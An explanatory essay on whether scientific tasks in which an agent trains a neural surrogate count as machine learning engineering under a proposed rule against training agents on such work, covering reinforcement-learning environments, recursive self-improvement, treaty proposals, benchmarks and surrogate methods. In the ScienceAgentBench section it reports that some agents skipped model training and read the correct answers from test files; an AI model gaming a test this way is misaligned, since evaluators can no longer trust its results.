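# Scientific-computing tasks that use machine learning as a tool: do they count as machine learning engineering?

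## The proposed exclusion and the tasks in dispute

AI agents are AI models that carry out tasks by running code and operating other software. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a practical task, a program scores the result, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Some of these tasks teach machine learning engineering, the work of building, training, debugging and improving machine learning models. Agents that do this work well can help build the next generation of AI. One idea for slowing that process is an exclusion rule that would bar developers from training agents on machine learning engineering tasks. The rule would be harder to apply in science, because physicists, chemists and biologists routinely use machine learning as a tool, so a task with a purely scientific goal may still have the agent train a model.

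### Predicting the flow around an obstacle

Suppose an agent has to predict how water moves around an obstacle in a channel. It receives 500 finished simulations, each for an obstacle of a different shape. Within two hours it must return the water's velocity throughout the channel for 100 new shapes. A program then compares its answers with reference answers the agent has never seen.

The textbook method is to run a simulator, a program that computes how a physical system behaves from the laws that govern it. For water, those laws are the Navier–Stokes equations, which are partial differential equations: they relate a quantity's rates of change in time and in each direction of space. The simulator divides the channel into small cells and time into small steps, then computes each cell's velocity and pressure from the values in neighbouring cells. If one shape takes twenty minutes, 100 shapes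 take about 33 hours, which is far over the agent's limit.

Training a neural network is much quicker. A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights, arranged in layers of simple operations that each feed the next. In this case the shape of the obstacle goes in and a map of velocities comes out. The weights start out random and the first maps are nonsense. To improve them the agent needs a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. A common choice is the average squared error:

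L(θ) = (1/500) Σ ‖f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the i-th shape, yᵢ is the simulator's velocity map for it, and f_θ is the network with weights θ. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight grows. Each training step changes the weights slightly to lower the loss, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. After thousands of steps, the network is a neural surrogate that imitates the slow simulator and produces a map for a new shape in a fraction of a second.

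A real attempt is messier than the formula. The agent sets aside some of the 500 simulations to check that the network has not merely memorised the rest, and it picks a number of layers. When the loss rises sharply instead of falling, the agent lowers η and restarts training. It notices that the remaining errors cluster in the wake behind the obstacle, so it changes the loss to give that region more weight. A fluid dynamicist would recognise this last change as physics, but the other steps would be familiar to anyone who trains language models.

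Most of the agent's actions in this task are machine learning engineering in the ordinary sense, which supports applying the exclusion rule. The case for an exemption rests on the task's goal, which is a scientific result that machine learning is one step towards. The network is tiny, makes predictions about water, and doesn't improve any general-purpose AI system. Both descriptions are accurate, so the rule's wording has to specify whether the agent's actions or the task's goal determines if the task is excluded.

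### How a training environment changes a model

The agent is also a neural network, far larger than the flow network, and its developer is training it too. The agent may delete the flow network after the task, but any changes the attempt made to the agent's weights remain.

A training environment consists of a task, the tools the agent may use and a verifier, the program that scores the result. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of hidden states, a set of actions, a rule for how actions change the state, a rule for what the agent observes, and a reward. In the flow task, the state is the computer with its files and running programs, an action is a piece of text or a command, an observation is what the computer prints back, and the reward is the verifier's score. A trajectory is the full record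 of one attempt.

The developer then trains the agent by comparing its attempts at the same task. In a widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the developer has the agent try a task several times and converts each score rᵢ into an advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ, where μ is the group's average score and σ its standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six fail and score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The developer adjusts the agent's weights, again by following a gradient, to make the words and commands in the successes more probable and those in the failures less so. The method also limits how far any one update can shift the agent's behaviour.

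In the standard form of this arithmetic, every word of an attempt shares that attempt's advantage. If the two successes trained a network while the six failures ran the simulator until time ran out, the update makes training a network more likely, along with everything else those two attempts did. The advantages in a group also add up to zero, so a step that all eight attempts share gets pushed down roughly as much as up, and the agent learns mainly from whatever separated success from failure. An agent that still botches its training runs therefore learns machine learning from the flow task, but once it trains small networks flawlessly and fails only because it mishandles the water at the channel walls, it learns mostly fluid mechanics.

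Developers look for tasks at the edge of what an agent can do, for the same reason. A task that the model always passes or always fails gives no training signal, because every advantage is then zero. For the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and the startups that supply them with environments. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

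The trade in such tasks is large. Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 a task, with contracts often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Most of the demand is for coding and office work, but there is some for science. Barber and Denain list a partnership on biology workflows between Anthropic and Benchling, a maker of laboratory software, though they do not know its exact terms. There is also demand for tasks that are undisputedly machine learning engineering. One company's list of wanted environments includes "speedrunning" nanoGPT, or training a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. AI laboratories also build environments in-house, partly because they have expertise in fields such as AI research, so a rule that bound only outside suppliers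 would probably miss many of the environments it was meant to cover.

NVIDIA's *How to Train Scientific Agents with Reinforcement Learning* describes the work of Edison Scientific, a company that works on automating scientific discovery. Edison runs a collection of training environments named Aviary, which covers literature research, biological data analysis and molecular cloning problems. In each environment, "reset" sets up the task and lists the tools, while "step" carries out the agent's action and returns an observation, a reward and a signal if the task has ended. Edison is using Aviary to train an agent to analyse biological data in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. At each step the agent views the notebook and edits one cell. Because notebooks outgrow the amount of text the model can take in, Edison removes most of the earlier history from view. It also compares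 individual steps, whereas standard GRPO compares whole attempts. NVIDIA presents the tasks as data analysis, and they may not involve neural networks. But a biologist working in a notebook would fit a model to data if the question called for one, and an agent free to choose its methods could do the same.

### Why anyone would withhold machine learning tasks

The exclusion rule is motivated by concern about a feedback loop, usually called recursive self-improvement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. If AI systems do more of this work, they can produce improvements that lead to more capable AI systems, which produce further improvements. Copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel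 and around the clock, within the limits of available computing power.

Beyond the concern about speed, Chan and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the defences against them, and that people could lose the detailed knowledge they need to catch errors in work they no longer do themselves. They acknowledge that this is uncertain, because shortages of computing power could slow the loop, automated research could also speed up work on safety, and AI tools could make oversight easier.

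The best outside estimate of how much AI R&D has accelerated comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluation group, examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning. Even so, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

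By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents wrote a great deal of research code and did a growing amount of troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, but very little high-level planning. A November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlighted how uneven the results were, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing 75% of the time at writing code for inference, the running of finished models.

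These numbers support arguments both for and against an exclusion rule. The flow agent watches a training run and works out why it has gone wrong, though on a small scale, which is a reason to take the overlap seriously. But agents already do this well, so withholding such tasks now would at most slow further gains.

The argument for intervening in training, rather than only forbidding certain uses, is that an ability is hard to contain once a model has it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, adds that restrictions aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. But the same ability also has uses that its critics want. OpenAI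 argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, though it concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### What the published proposals would restrict

Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, comes closest to a rule about training. He examines how governments could check compliance with an international halt to the most advanced AI research, and bases his analysis on a 2025 draft agreement that combines controls on AI chips with restrictions on research. Two of the 28 mechanisms he catalogues are most directly relevant to the exclusion rule.

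One mechanism would stop developers from creating AI systems that could automate forbidden research. An agreement might require that code make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It might also require the finished model to score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research ability, which measure how well a system can do the work that produces better general-purpose AI. Scher acknowledges that a serious weakness of this threshold is that a low score does not prove the model lacks the ability, because evaluators cannot currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do. The other mechanism is non-proliferation, which would keep algorithms and valuable data, including "high-quality RL environments", from spreading beyond the organisations that hold them.

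None of these measures distinguishes machine learning engineering from other tasks. The 5% cap covers all code, so if it extends to reinforcement learning, a conventional fluid simulator counts toward it just as a script for training a language model does. The benchmark cap applies regardless of how a model gained its ability. Non-proliferation restricts who may hold an environment but lets holders train on it. Scher also declines to say which research an agreement should ban, and mentions only in general terms that inspectors might review training data.

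Other writers draw the line by aim. *The Closing Window* would ideally restrict only research that increases general AI capabilities, and likewise leaves the exact scope to others. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* would give an international project a monopoly on training runs that exceed a set amount of computation and also aim at AI that can "meaningfully automate ML research and engineering", at chip design, or at technologies such as engineered pathogens. Forethought's proposal names the right ability but applies to whole training runs, and a developer could include the same flow task in a run with that aim or in one without it.

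The proposals with the most political weight in late 2026 do not restrict training tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has set a 14-day wait before the company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Amodei's wait governs how people use a finished model, so a company could comply fully and still train that model on ten thousand machine learning tasks.

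No published proposal appears to mention machine learning engineering environments by name. The exclusion rule is under discussion and has no agreed text, so anyone who wants to apply it to the flow task must first define machine learning engineering.

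## What counts as machine learning engineering

An exclusion rule could define machine learning engineering by what the agent does, by what it works on, or by what the work leads to. Stated exactly, the three definitions are:

- By activity: a task counts if completing it involves building, training, debugging or improving a machine learning model, whatever the model is for.
- By object: a task counts if the agent is working on a general-purpose AI system, such as a large language model, or on methods for making one.
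- By effect: a task counts if it makes AI systems more capable, or better at the research that produces more capable ones.

Existing classifications don't settle the choice. Li and colleagues sort agent environments into eight domains, including code, games, tool use and specialist fields. None is machine learning engineering, and the flow task could go under code or specialist fields.

### Training a model, whatever it is for

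Benchmarks mostly follow the activity definition. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) built *MLE-bench* by turning 75 past Kaggle competitions into tests for agents. Kaggle is a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The team started from 5,673 finished competitions, dropped the less carefully vetted ones and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two engineers from leading AI companies checked each competition that made the final set. The first criterion was that winning a medal had to require machine learning skills relevant to modern practice.

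The rules require agents to train a model. An agent has up to 24 hours and a computer with one graphics chip, and it submits a file of predictions for a program to score. A separate model has to produce the predictions, so the agent may not label the data by hand or fill in answers from its own knowledge of the world. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues explain that this rule keeps agents from reciting remembered answers and ensures that they do machine learning engineering. The subject of the predictions doesn't matter, and the competitions cover dog breeds, taxi fares and insults in online comments.

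They also cover a lot of science. The paper and the code repository for OpenAI's *MLE-bench* together give the full list, and ten of the 75 competitions have a physical, chemical or molecular target. Their subjects are:

- transparent conductors
- magnetic coupling between atoms
- the breakdown of mRNA
- chemical structures shown in images
- neutrinos
- volcanic eruptions
- underground salt deposits
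- aircraft condensation trails
- the search for extraterrestrial radio signals
- air pressure in a mechanical ventilator

Adding ecology, plant identification, plant disease and medical imaging brings the total to 37, or about half. Both counts are based on the competitions' titles and involve some judgement. Someone could reasonably add the competition on telling icebergs from ships, or object that reading chest X-rays is medical practice rather than science. But science would be a substantial part of the benchmark under any sensible count.

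The magnetic coupling competition closely resembles the flow task. Chemists use the strength of the magnetic interaction between two atoms to work out a molecule's structure. Calculating it from quantum mechanics takes days or weeks for each molecule, so the university researchers who set the competition asked for a fast model and provided about 4.66 million examples to train it on. A neural network that wins this competition is a neural surrogate, like the agent's flow network. The mRNA competition is similar in form, but competitors get only 2,400 examples from which to learn how quickly the molecules used in COVID-19 vaccines degrade.

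A side experiment bears on whether the purpose of such a task matters. To check whether GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, relied on remembered solutions, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove the competition's name and any text that an agent didn't strictly need. In the magnetic coupling task, this cut the explanation of why chemists want the numbers and left the data format and the scoring rule. GPT-4o won medals 8.5% of the time with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the stripped ones. These are averages over all 75 competitions for one old model, and the stripped chemistry task still mentions molecules, but the result fits the activity definition's idea that the work stays the same whatever it is for.

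Other machine learning benchmarks contain less science. MLE-Dojo, released in 2025, also draws on Kaggle. It has more than 200 competitions, and developers can use it to train agents as well as test them. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training research agents, lists all 13 tasks in MLGym. They include predicting house prices, classifying photographs, training a language model and learning to play a simplified version of the video game Breakout. None of the 13 has a natural-science target. Some barely fit the activity definition. MLGym includes a classic logic problem and three games from game theory, such as the prisoner's dilemma, for which an agent could write a good strategy without training anything.

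Two further benchmarks test work similar to what AI companies do. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, has seven tasks, including speeding up a low-level program for graphics chips and using small experiments to work out how best to train a larger language model. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) takes seven tasks from competitions at machine learning conferences. They cover pretraining (the initial large-scale training of a model), fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), compressing models and merging them. Its rationale is that benchmarks for general machine learning already existed, but few tests measured whether agents could speed up AI research itself. So benchmark builders already distinguish general machine learning from research on AI.

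Scientists' own benchmarks also include machine learning. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has 102 tasks drawn from 44 peer-reviewed papers in bioinformatics, computational chemistry, geographical information science, and psychology and cognitive neuroscience. Nine specialists checked that the tasks were realistic. The agent has to write a complete Python program for each task, and some of the programs train neural networks. One network predicts whether a drug is toxic and whether US regulators approved it. Another learns how strongly drugs bind to proteins, then ranks antiviral drugs by how well they might bind to a protein from the COVID-19 virus. Others count fruit-fly cells in microscope images or predict which molecules act against HIV. Of the first 26 tasks in the dataset, five are labelled "deep learning", meaning neural networks with many layers. Many of the rest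 don't involve training a model, such as mapping gaps in Toronto's fire service or working out from motion sensors when a person fell asleep.

To pass the toxicity task, the network has to score at least 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That task could move to MLE-bench with hardly any changes, and the mRNA competition could move the other way. So far, people have called such tasks science or machine learning engineering depending on who collected them. The machine learning can also be the hard part. Chen and colleagues found that one of their best agents failed in bioinformatics and chemistry mostly when processing the data and developing the model. In reinforcement learning, those steps would determine whether the agent succeeded, so it would learn most about them.

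The activity definition is easy to check, because an inspector can read a trajectory and see whether the agent trained a model. Its weakness is that it covers too much. A student who fits a straight line to measurements chooses the slope a and intercept b that minimise

L(a, b) = (1/n) Σ (axᵢ + b − yᵢ)²

which is the same average squared error as in the flow task, with two adjustable values instead of a whole network of them. Taken literally, the definition would cover much of quantitative science. A usable rule would need a cutoff, such as counting only neural networks.

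Even with a cutoff, a task's goal often leaves the method open. Chen and colleagues describe tasks where the reference solution trains a neural network but a random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, does well enough. They also found that some agents, when asked to develop a model, skipped the training and read the correct answers from the test files, so the team had to replace those answers with dummy values.

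### Working on general-purpose AI

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, defines AI R&D as the activities involved in developing and improving AI systems, including research on safety and security. This defines the work by what is being developed, but loosely, since someone could call the flow network an AI system. Adding "general-purpose" before "AI systems" would exclude it.

The object definition is narrower than the activity definition in some ways, but it also covers work that the activity definition leaves out. For example, writing the software that runs a finished language model for its users involves no training, but it is plainly work on general-purpose AI. Much safety research is also work on general-purpose AI, so a rule that used the object definition would withhold those tasks too unless it made an exception.

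The most detailed legal wording is in the draft treaty that Scher used as the basis for his study of verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Article VIII restricts only research that would materially advance towards such a system or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds:

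- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computing power it needs
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities, or for evading the treaty's limits on computing
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would class each restricted activity as prohibited or controlled. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research, and would monitor controlled research and make it available for review. The body could revise the categories as the technology changed.

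The same article says that application-specific research is "permitted and encouraged", provided that it does not advance general cognitive capabilities. The examples include medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks. Article VIII therefore combines an object definition with an effect definition. A chemist may train networks to predict the properties of molecules, but if she discovers a training method that would also make language models far cheaper to build, the permission no longer covers that part of her work.

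Article VIII governs research by people and organisations, while an exclusion rule would govern which tasks developers use to train agents. These two kinds of work have different products, which is a reason not to copy Article VIII's permission into the rule. If it were copied, the flow task would be exempt, because fluid dynamics is a specific application.

When an engineer trains a neural network to predict water flow for a research project, the main product is the network, which can do only that. She also gains some skill, but she can apply it only to as much work as one person can do. When a developer trains an agent on the same task, the product is the change in the agent's weights. Nobody needs the flow network the agent builds, because the verifier already has the reference answers. The developer can then run thousands of copies of the agent on any problem, including training its successor.

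It makes sense to judge the engineer's project by its application, because that is what the project delivers, but the application is a by-product of the agent's training. An exemption copied from Article VIII would cover every scientific task, including one where the agent spends the entire two hours debugging a neural network.

The treaty addresses skill only in people. Article IX requires governments to keep in contact with researchers in areas adjacent to restricted work. Suggested measures include interviewing some of them, tracking where they are employed and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this could be feasible because few people are involved, and estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. A researcher with relevant skills could keep working in an applied field while officials kept track of her. This approach works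 poorly for AI agents, because a company can move an agent from fluid dynamics to language models by changing its instructions.

Article VIII also bars governments from assisting prohibited research by "teaching" it. Even if a court counted training an agent as teaching, this ban wouldn't cover the flow task, because predicting water flow isn't prohibited research.

The treaty's limits on computing would affect agents more directly. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would need 7.3 days to reach the lower limit. The flow network's two hours on a single H100 come to about 1/1,400 of that, so it would need no approval. Training the agent itself might well exceed one of the limits, but they apply to the amount of computing, regardless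 of the tasks.

### Making AI more capable

The effect definition is closest to the reason for having an exclusion rule, which is to limit how well AI can do AI research. For a training environment, it can take the form of a comparison. Let A(θ) be the score of an agent with weights θ on some measure of AI research ability. A developer trains one copy of the agent on a mix of tasks that includes the set T, and another copy for just as long on a mix without T. The tasks in T count as machine learning engineering if

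A(θ with T) − A(θ without T) > ε

where ε is the smallest improvement that the authors of the rule care about.

This version concerns the effect on the agent, whereas Article VIII's condition and the proposal in *The Closing Window* to restrict research that increases general capabilities concern the effect of the research itself. In the flow task, a network that predicts water flow doesn't make any general-purpose AI system more capable, so a rule based only on the network's effects would always allow the task. But doing the task might or might not make the agent itself more capable.

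Nobody can tell from a task's description whether it meets this definition. Checking requires two training runs, which would be far too expensive to repeat for thousands of tasks, and the answer could change with every new agent. The definition might also cover tasks that no one would call machine learning. AI research involves a lot of ordinary programming, so a task on finding bugs in a web server could improve an agent's score by more than ε.

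AI companies already use effect definitions in their safety frameworks, the policies that tie stronger safeguards to dangerous levels of ability. The versions from the first half of 2025 set these thresholds for AI research:

| Company | Lower or first threshold | Higher or second threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes a generation's worth of progress take a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
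| Anthropic | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | The model could dramatically accelerate the rate of AI progress |
| Google DeepMind | People have used the model to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost |

OpenAI and Anthropic compare the model with a human employee at their lower threshold and look at the speed of progress at their higher one. Google DeepMind treats acceleration and automation as separate thresholds. All of these thresholds depend on what a model can do for AI research, or has already done, and not on which tasks the developer used to train it.

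Companies give a model test tasks to find out how close it is to a threshold, and some of these tasks are applied machine learning. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed MLE-bench as a measure for the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had at the time. OpenAI later included MLE-bench results in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a set of AI research tests in which the model had to improve a time-series forecast, train a simulated four-legged robot to move, make code for AI chips run faster, and train a language model more efficiently.

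So these companies have treated skill at applied machine learning as evidence of AI research ability. This gives limited support for counting applied tasks under the effect definition, because a task can be a good test of an ability without being a good way to teach it.

The tests also measure only part of the ability. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that Kaggle competitions come with a clear problem, clean data and a fixed scoring method, whereas AI researchers often have to work out all three. The competitions do test several core parts of the job, such as preparing large datasets, managing long training runs and finding out why a model performs badly. In 2024 the team thought a model that solved a large share of MLE-bench could probably carry out many open-ended machine learning tasks, but they still wanted tests closer to the work of training large language models.

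### The flow task under each definition

The flow task is machine learning engineering under the activity definition, because the agent builds and trains a network. But an agent that made a conventional simulator twenty times faster could finish within the two hours and get the same score without training anything. The activity definition is therefore easier to apply to a finished attempt than to a task no agent has tried yet.

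Under the object definition, the flow task is not machine learning engineering, because the network predicts the velocity of water and isn't part of any general-purpose system. The same reasoning excludes the competitions on mRNA and magnetic coupling, and most of the others in MLE-bench. One of the few that might still count involves building a model to predict which of two chatbots' answers a person will prefer, which is useful for training chatbots. A rule based on this definition would therefore let developers train agents on most of MLE-bench, which OpenAI built to measure machine learning engineering.

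If we classify a task by its effect on an agent's AI research ability, the answer depends on the agent. An agent that still makes mistakes in its training runs could learn a skill that it can also use on language models, while one that already trains small networks reliably might gain little. The same environment could then count as machine learning engineering for this year's agent but not for next year's.

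## Neural surrogates: training a network to stand in for a simulation

Neural surrogates like the flow network can stand in for slow measurements as well as slow simulations. They are useful when people need to answer many versions of one question. A car designer may want the air pressure on thousands of candidate body shapes, and a forecaster may want to run a weather model from dozens of slightly different starting points.

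Not every fast substitute for a simulation is a neural network. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, mention several older kinds, including reduced-order models and Gaussian processes. To build a reduced-order model, a scientist takes some finished simulations and finds a few patterns, φ₁ to φₘ, that reproduce them well when added together in the right amounts. A new solution then has the form

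u ≈ c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … + cₘφₘ

and the computer only has to find the m amounts, where the full simulation has to find a value for every cell. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts a new result by combining known ones, with more weight on those whose inputs are similar. Each prediction comes with an estimate of its likely error. Both methods learn from data, but an agent that used them would not train a neural network, so an exclusion rule with a cutoff at neural networks would not cover its work.

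Using a surrogate is also different from building one. A biologist who gives a protein's sequence to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, gets a predicted structure that can replace months of laboratory measurement, without training a network. An agent that does the same prepares an input file and reads the output, and learns no more about machine learning than it would from running any other program.

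Agents that do build surrogates mostly meet three forms, which differ in what the network learns from.

### Learning from finished simulations

In operator learning, the network learns from pairs of inputs and solutions, as in the flow task. An operator is a rule that turns one function into another, such as the rule that turns an obstacle's shape into a map of velocities. A common loss is the average relative error:

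J(θ) = (1/N) Σ ‖uⱼ − G_θ(aⱼ)‖ / ‖uⱼ‖

Here aⱼ is an input, uⱼ is the simulator's solution for it, and G_θ is the network with weights θ. Dividing by the size of the true solution makes a 1% error count equally in slow and fast currents. With plain squared error, fast currents would dominate training.

The best-known network of this kind is the Fourier neural operator, which researchers introduced in 2020. It passes a field g, a list of numbers at every point of a grid, through several layers. Slightly simplified, one layer of the version that Huang and Stuart tested is

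g_new = g + σ( F⁻¹(R · F(g)) + Wg + b )

F is the Fourier transform, which rewrites the field as a sum of waves. R discards the shortest waves and multiplies each remaining one by a matrix of learned weights, and F⁻¹ turns the result back into a field. Since a long wave spans the whole grid, this step lets every point affect every other. That suits fluids, because an obstacle changes the pressure far away. W and b are also learned, but they act on each point separately. σ is a fixed nonlinear function that the layer applies to every number. Without it, the stacked layers could only represent linear relationships.

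Huang and Stuart trained such networks to predict the pressure of water seeping through uneven rock, a standard test problem known as Darcy flow. Raising the number of training simulations from 1,000 to 8,000 cut the error from 0.92% to 0.49%. A network with twice the width and one more layer only brought it down to 0.47%. Anyone who trains a network for any purpose has to make the same judgement about whether more data, a bigger network or better training would help most.

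### Learning from the equation

A physics-informed neural network can learn without any finished simulations. It takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there, u_θ(x, t). Training pushes the network to satisfy the equation, written as E[u] = 0, at many chosen points. For heat spreading along a rod, E[u] is ∂u/∂t − κ ∂²u/∂x², where κ measures how well the rod conducts heat. The loss has up to three parts:

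L(θ) = λ₁ · mean |E[u_θ]|² + λ₂ · mean |u_θ − u_boundary|² + λ₃ · mean |u_θ − u_measured|²

The first part is the equation residual, the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation. The second compares the output with the known values at the edges and at the starting time, and the third compares it with any measurements.

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are hard to balance. A rod at zero degrees everywhere satisfies the heat equation, so if λ₂ is too small, training can settle near that answer even when one end of the rod is supposed to be hot. If λ₂ is too large, the network fits the ends but fits the equation poorly between them. The parts of the loss also have different units, and the second derivative in the residual can make its gradient far larger than the others. The relative sizes of these gradients change during training, so weights that work at the start may fail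 later. The choice of optimizer also matters. Even a low loss can be misleading. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, warns that a small residual does not guarantee an accurate solution.

A basic physics-informed network solves only one problem, so a new obstacle would require retraining. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reports that conventional solvers are orders of magnitude faster for problems like this. It also reports that these networks have had some success with inverse problems, in which a scientist works backwards from measurements to an unknown quantity.

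A physics-informed network that also takes the settings of a problem as inputs can serve as a surrogate for a whole family of problems. *A Data-Free, Physics-Informed Surrogate Solver for Drift Kinetic Equation* (2026) describes one for particles drifting in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. One full calculation typically calls the solver 13,130 times, and the network handles each call 7.66 times faster on an ordinary processor.

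### Energies and forces between atoms

The third form, the interatomic potential, is common in chemistry and materials science. To simulate a molecule's motion, a program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms forward by about a millionth of a billionth of a second, and repeats this millions of times. Computing the forces from quantum mechanics is slow. With density functional theory, the most widely used method, doubling the number of electrons typically makes each step take about eight times as long.

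A neural interatomic potential replaces the quantum calculation. The network looks at each atom's surroundings, assigns the atom an energy, and adds these up. The force on an atom is the negative gradient of the total with respect to the atom's position rᵢ:

E_θ = Σ ε_θ(surroundings of atom i),  Fᵢ = −∂E_θ/∂rᵢ

The minus sign means atoms move towards lower energy. Deriving all the forces from one energy keeps the simulated molecule from steadily gaining or losing energy for no physical reason, which could happen if the network predicted forces directly.

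Training compares the predicted energies and forces with quantum calculations, so these two parts of the loss need balancing too. Rotating a molecule must not change its energy, so many of these networks have that symmetry built in. Choosing such a network has no close counterpart in training a language model.

### When a surrogate pays for itself

Suppose a simulation takes 10 hours, a scientist needs 1,000 runs as training data, and training takes 200 hours. The surrogate costs 1,000 × 10 + 200 = 10,200 hours before anyone can use it. If a call to the network takes almost no time, each use saves 10 hours, so the surrogate pays for itself after 1,020 uses. Zhang, Marwah and colleagues (2026), in *Breakeven complexity*, give the general formula:

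N* = B / (C_solver − C_network)

B is the compute needed to produce the data and train the network, and the other two terms are the compute needed for one solver run and one network call. If a network call takes as much compute as a solver run, the surrogate saves no compute, however many times it is used.

The training data accounts for 1,000 of the 1,020 uses in this example. Huang and Wang point out in their review that the break-even number is always larger than the number of training examples if each example requires at least one solver run. A large speedup per call can therefore speed up the whole job only slightly. They calculate that in the main application of the original paper on Fourier neural operators, a network 440 times faster per call made the full calculation only about 1.5 times faster.

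By the same calculation, the 500 finished simulations in the flow task represent about 167 hours of computing, while simulating the 100 new shapes directly would take 33. An agent that had to generate its own training data would use less computing time by skipping the network. Training one makes sense here only because the task supplies the finished simulations, so whoever writes the task largely decides whether the agent does machine learning.

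The example also assumes that the surrogate is as accurate as the 10-hour simulation, which it usually isn't. Solvers can also run faster if the user accepts a coarser grid. If a coarse simulation matched the surrogate's accuracy in one hour, the number of uses needed for the surrogate to break even would rise to 10,200.

### Weak baselines

McGreivy and Hakim reviewed research published up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve equations from fluid dynamics. They checked whether each paper compared its network with a conventional solver at equal accuracy or equal running time, and whether that solver was efficient for the problem. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a conventional solver, 60 failed at least one of these tests.

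McGreivy and Hakim then redid ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, and the conventional solver did better in seven. A Fourier neural operator that had seemed 1,000 times faster turned out to be 7 times faster. Another network went from 24 times faster to 10 times slower. The review left out physics-informed networks because their disadvantage on such problems was already well known.

Fairer comparisons since then have had mixed results. Huang and Stuart compared surrogates with conventional solvers on three problems, which were seepage through rock, a swirling two-dimensional flow and the air pressure on a car. Their test favored the surrogates because it left out the computation needed to generate data and train the networks. The networks were faster on all three problems at low to moderate accuracy, but the solvers were faster on all three at high accuracy. In the seepage problem,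 the network did more arithmetic than the solver and was faster only because its operations run so efficiently on modern chips.

Zhang and colleagues counted all the resources used except those for the initial training of ready-made models, and compared each network with an equally accurate solver. On simple textbook equations, the surrogates often needed hundreds of thousands of calls to break even. On flows past several obstacles, they typically needed only a few thousand, because those simulations take a lot of computation and are hard to speed up without losing accuracy. Coarsening the grid enough to save just 10% of the time sharply increased the error. The flow task is one of these more favourable cases, but 100 new shapes would still be far too few to break even.

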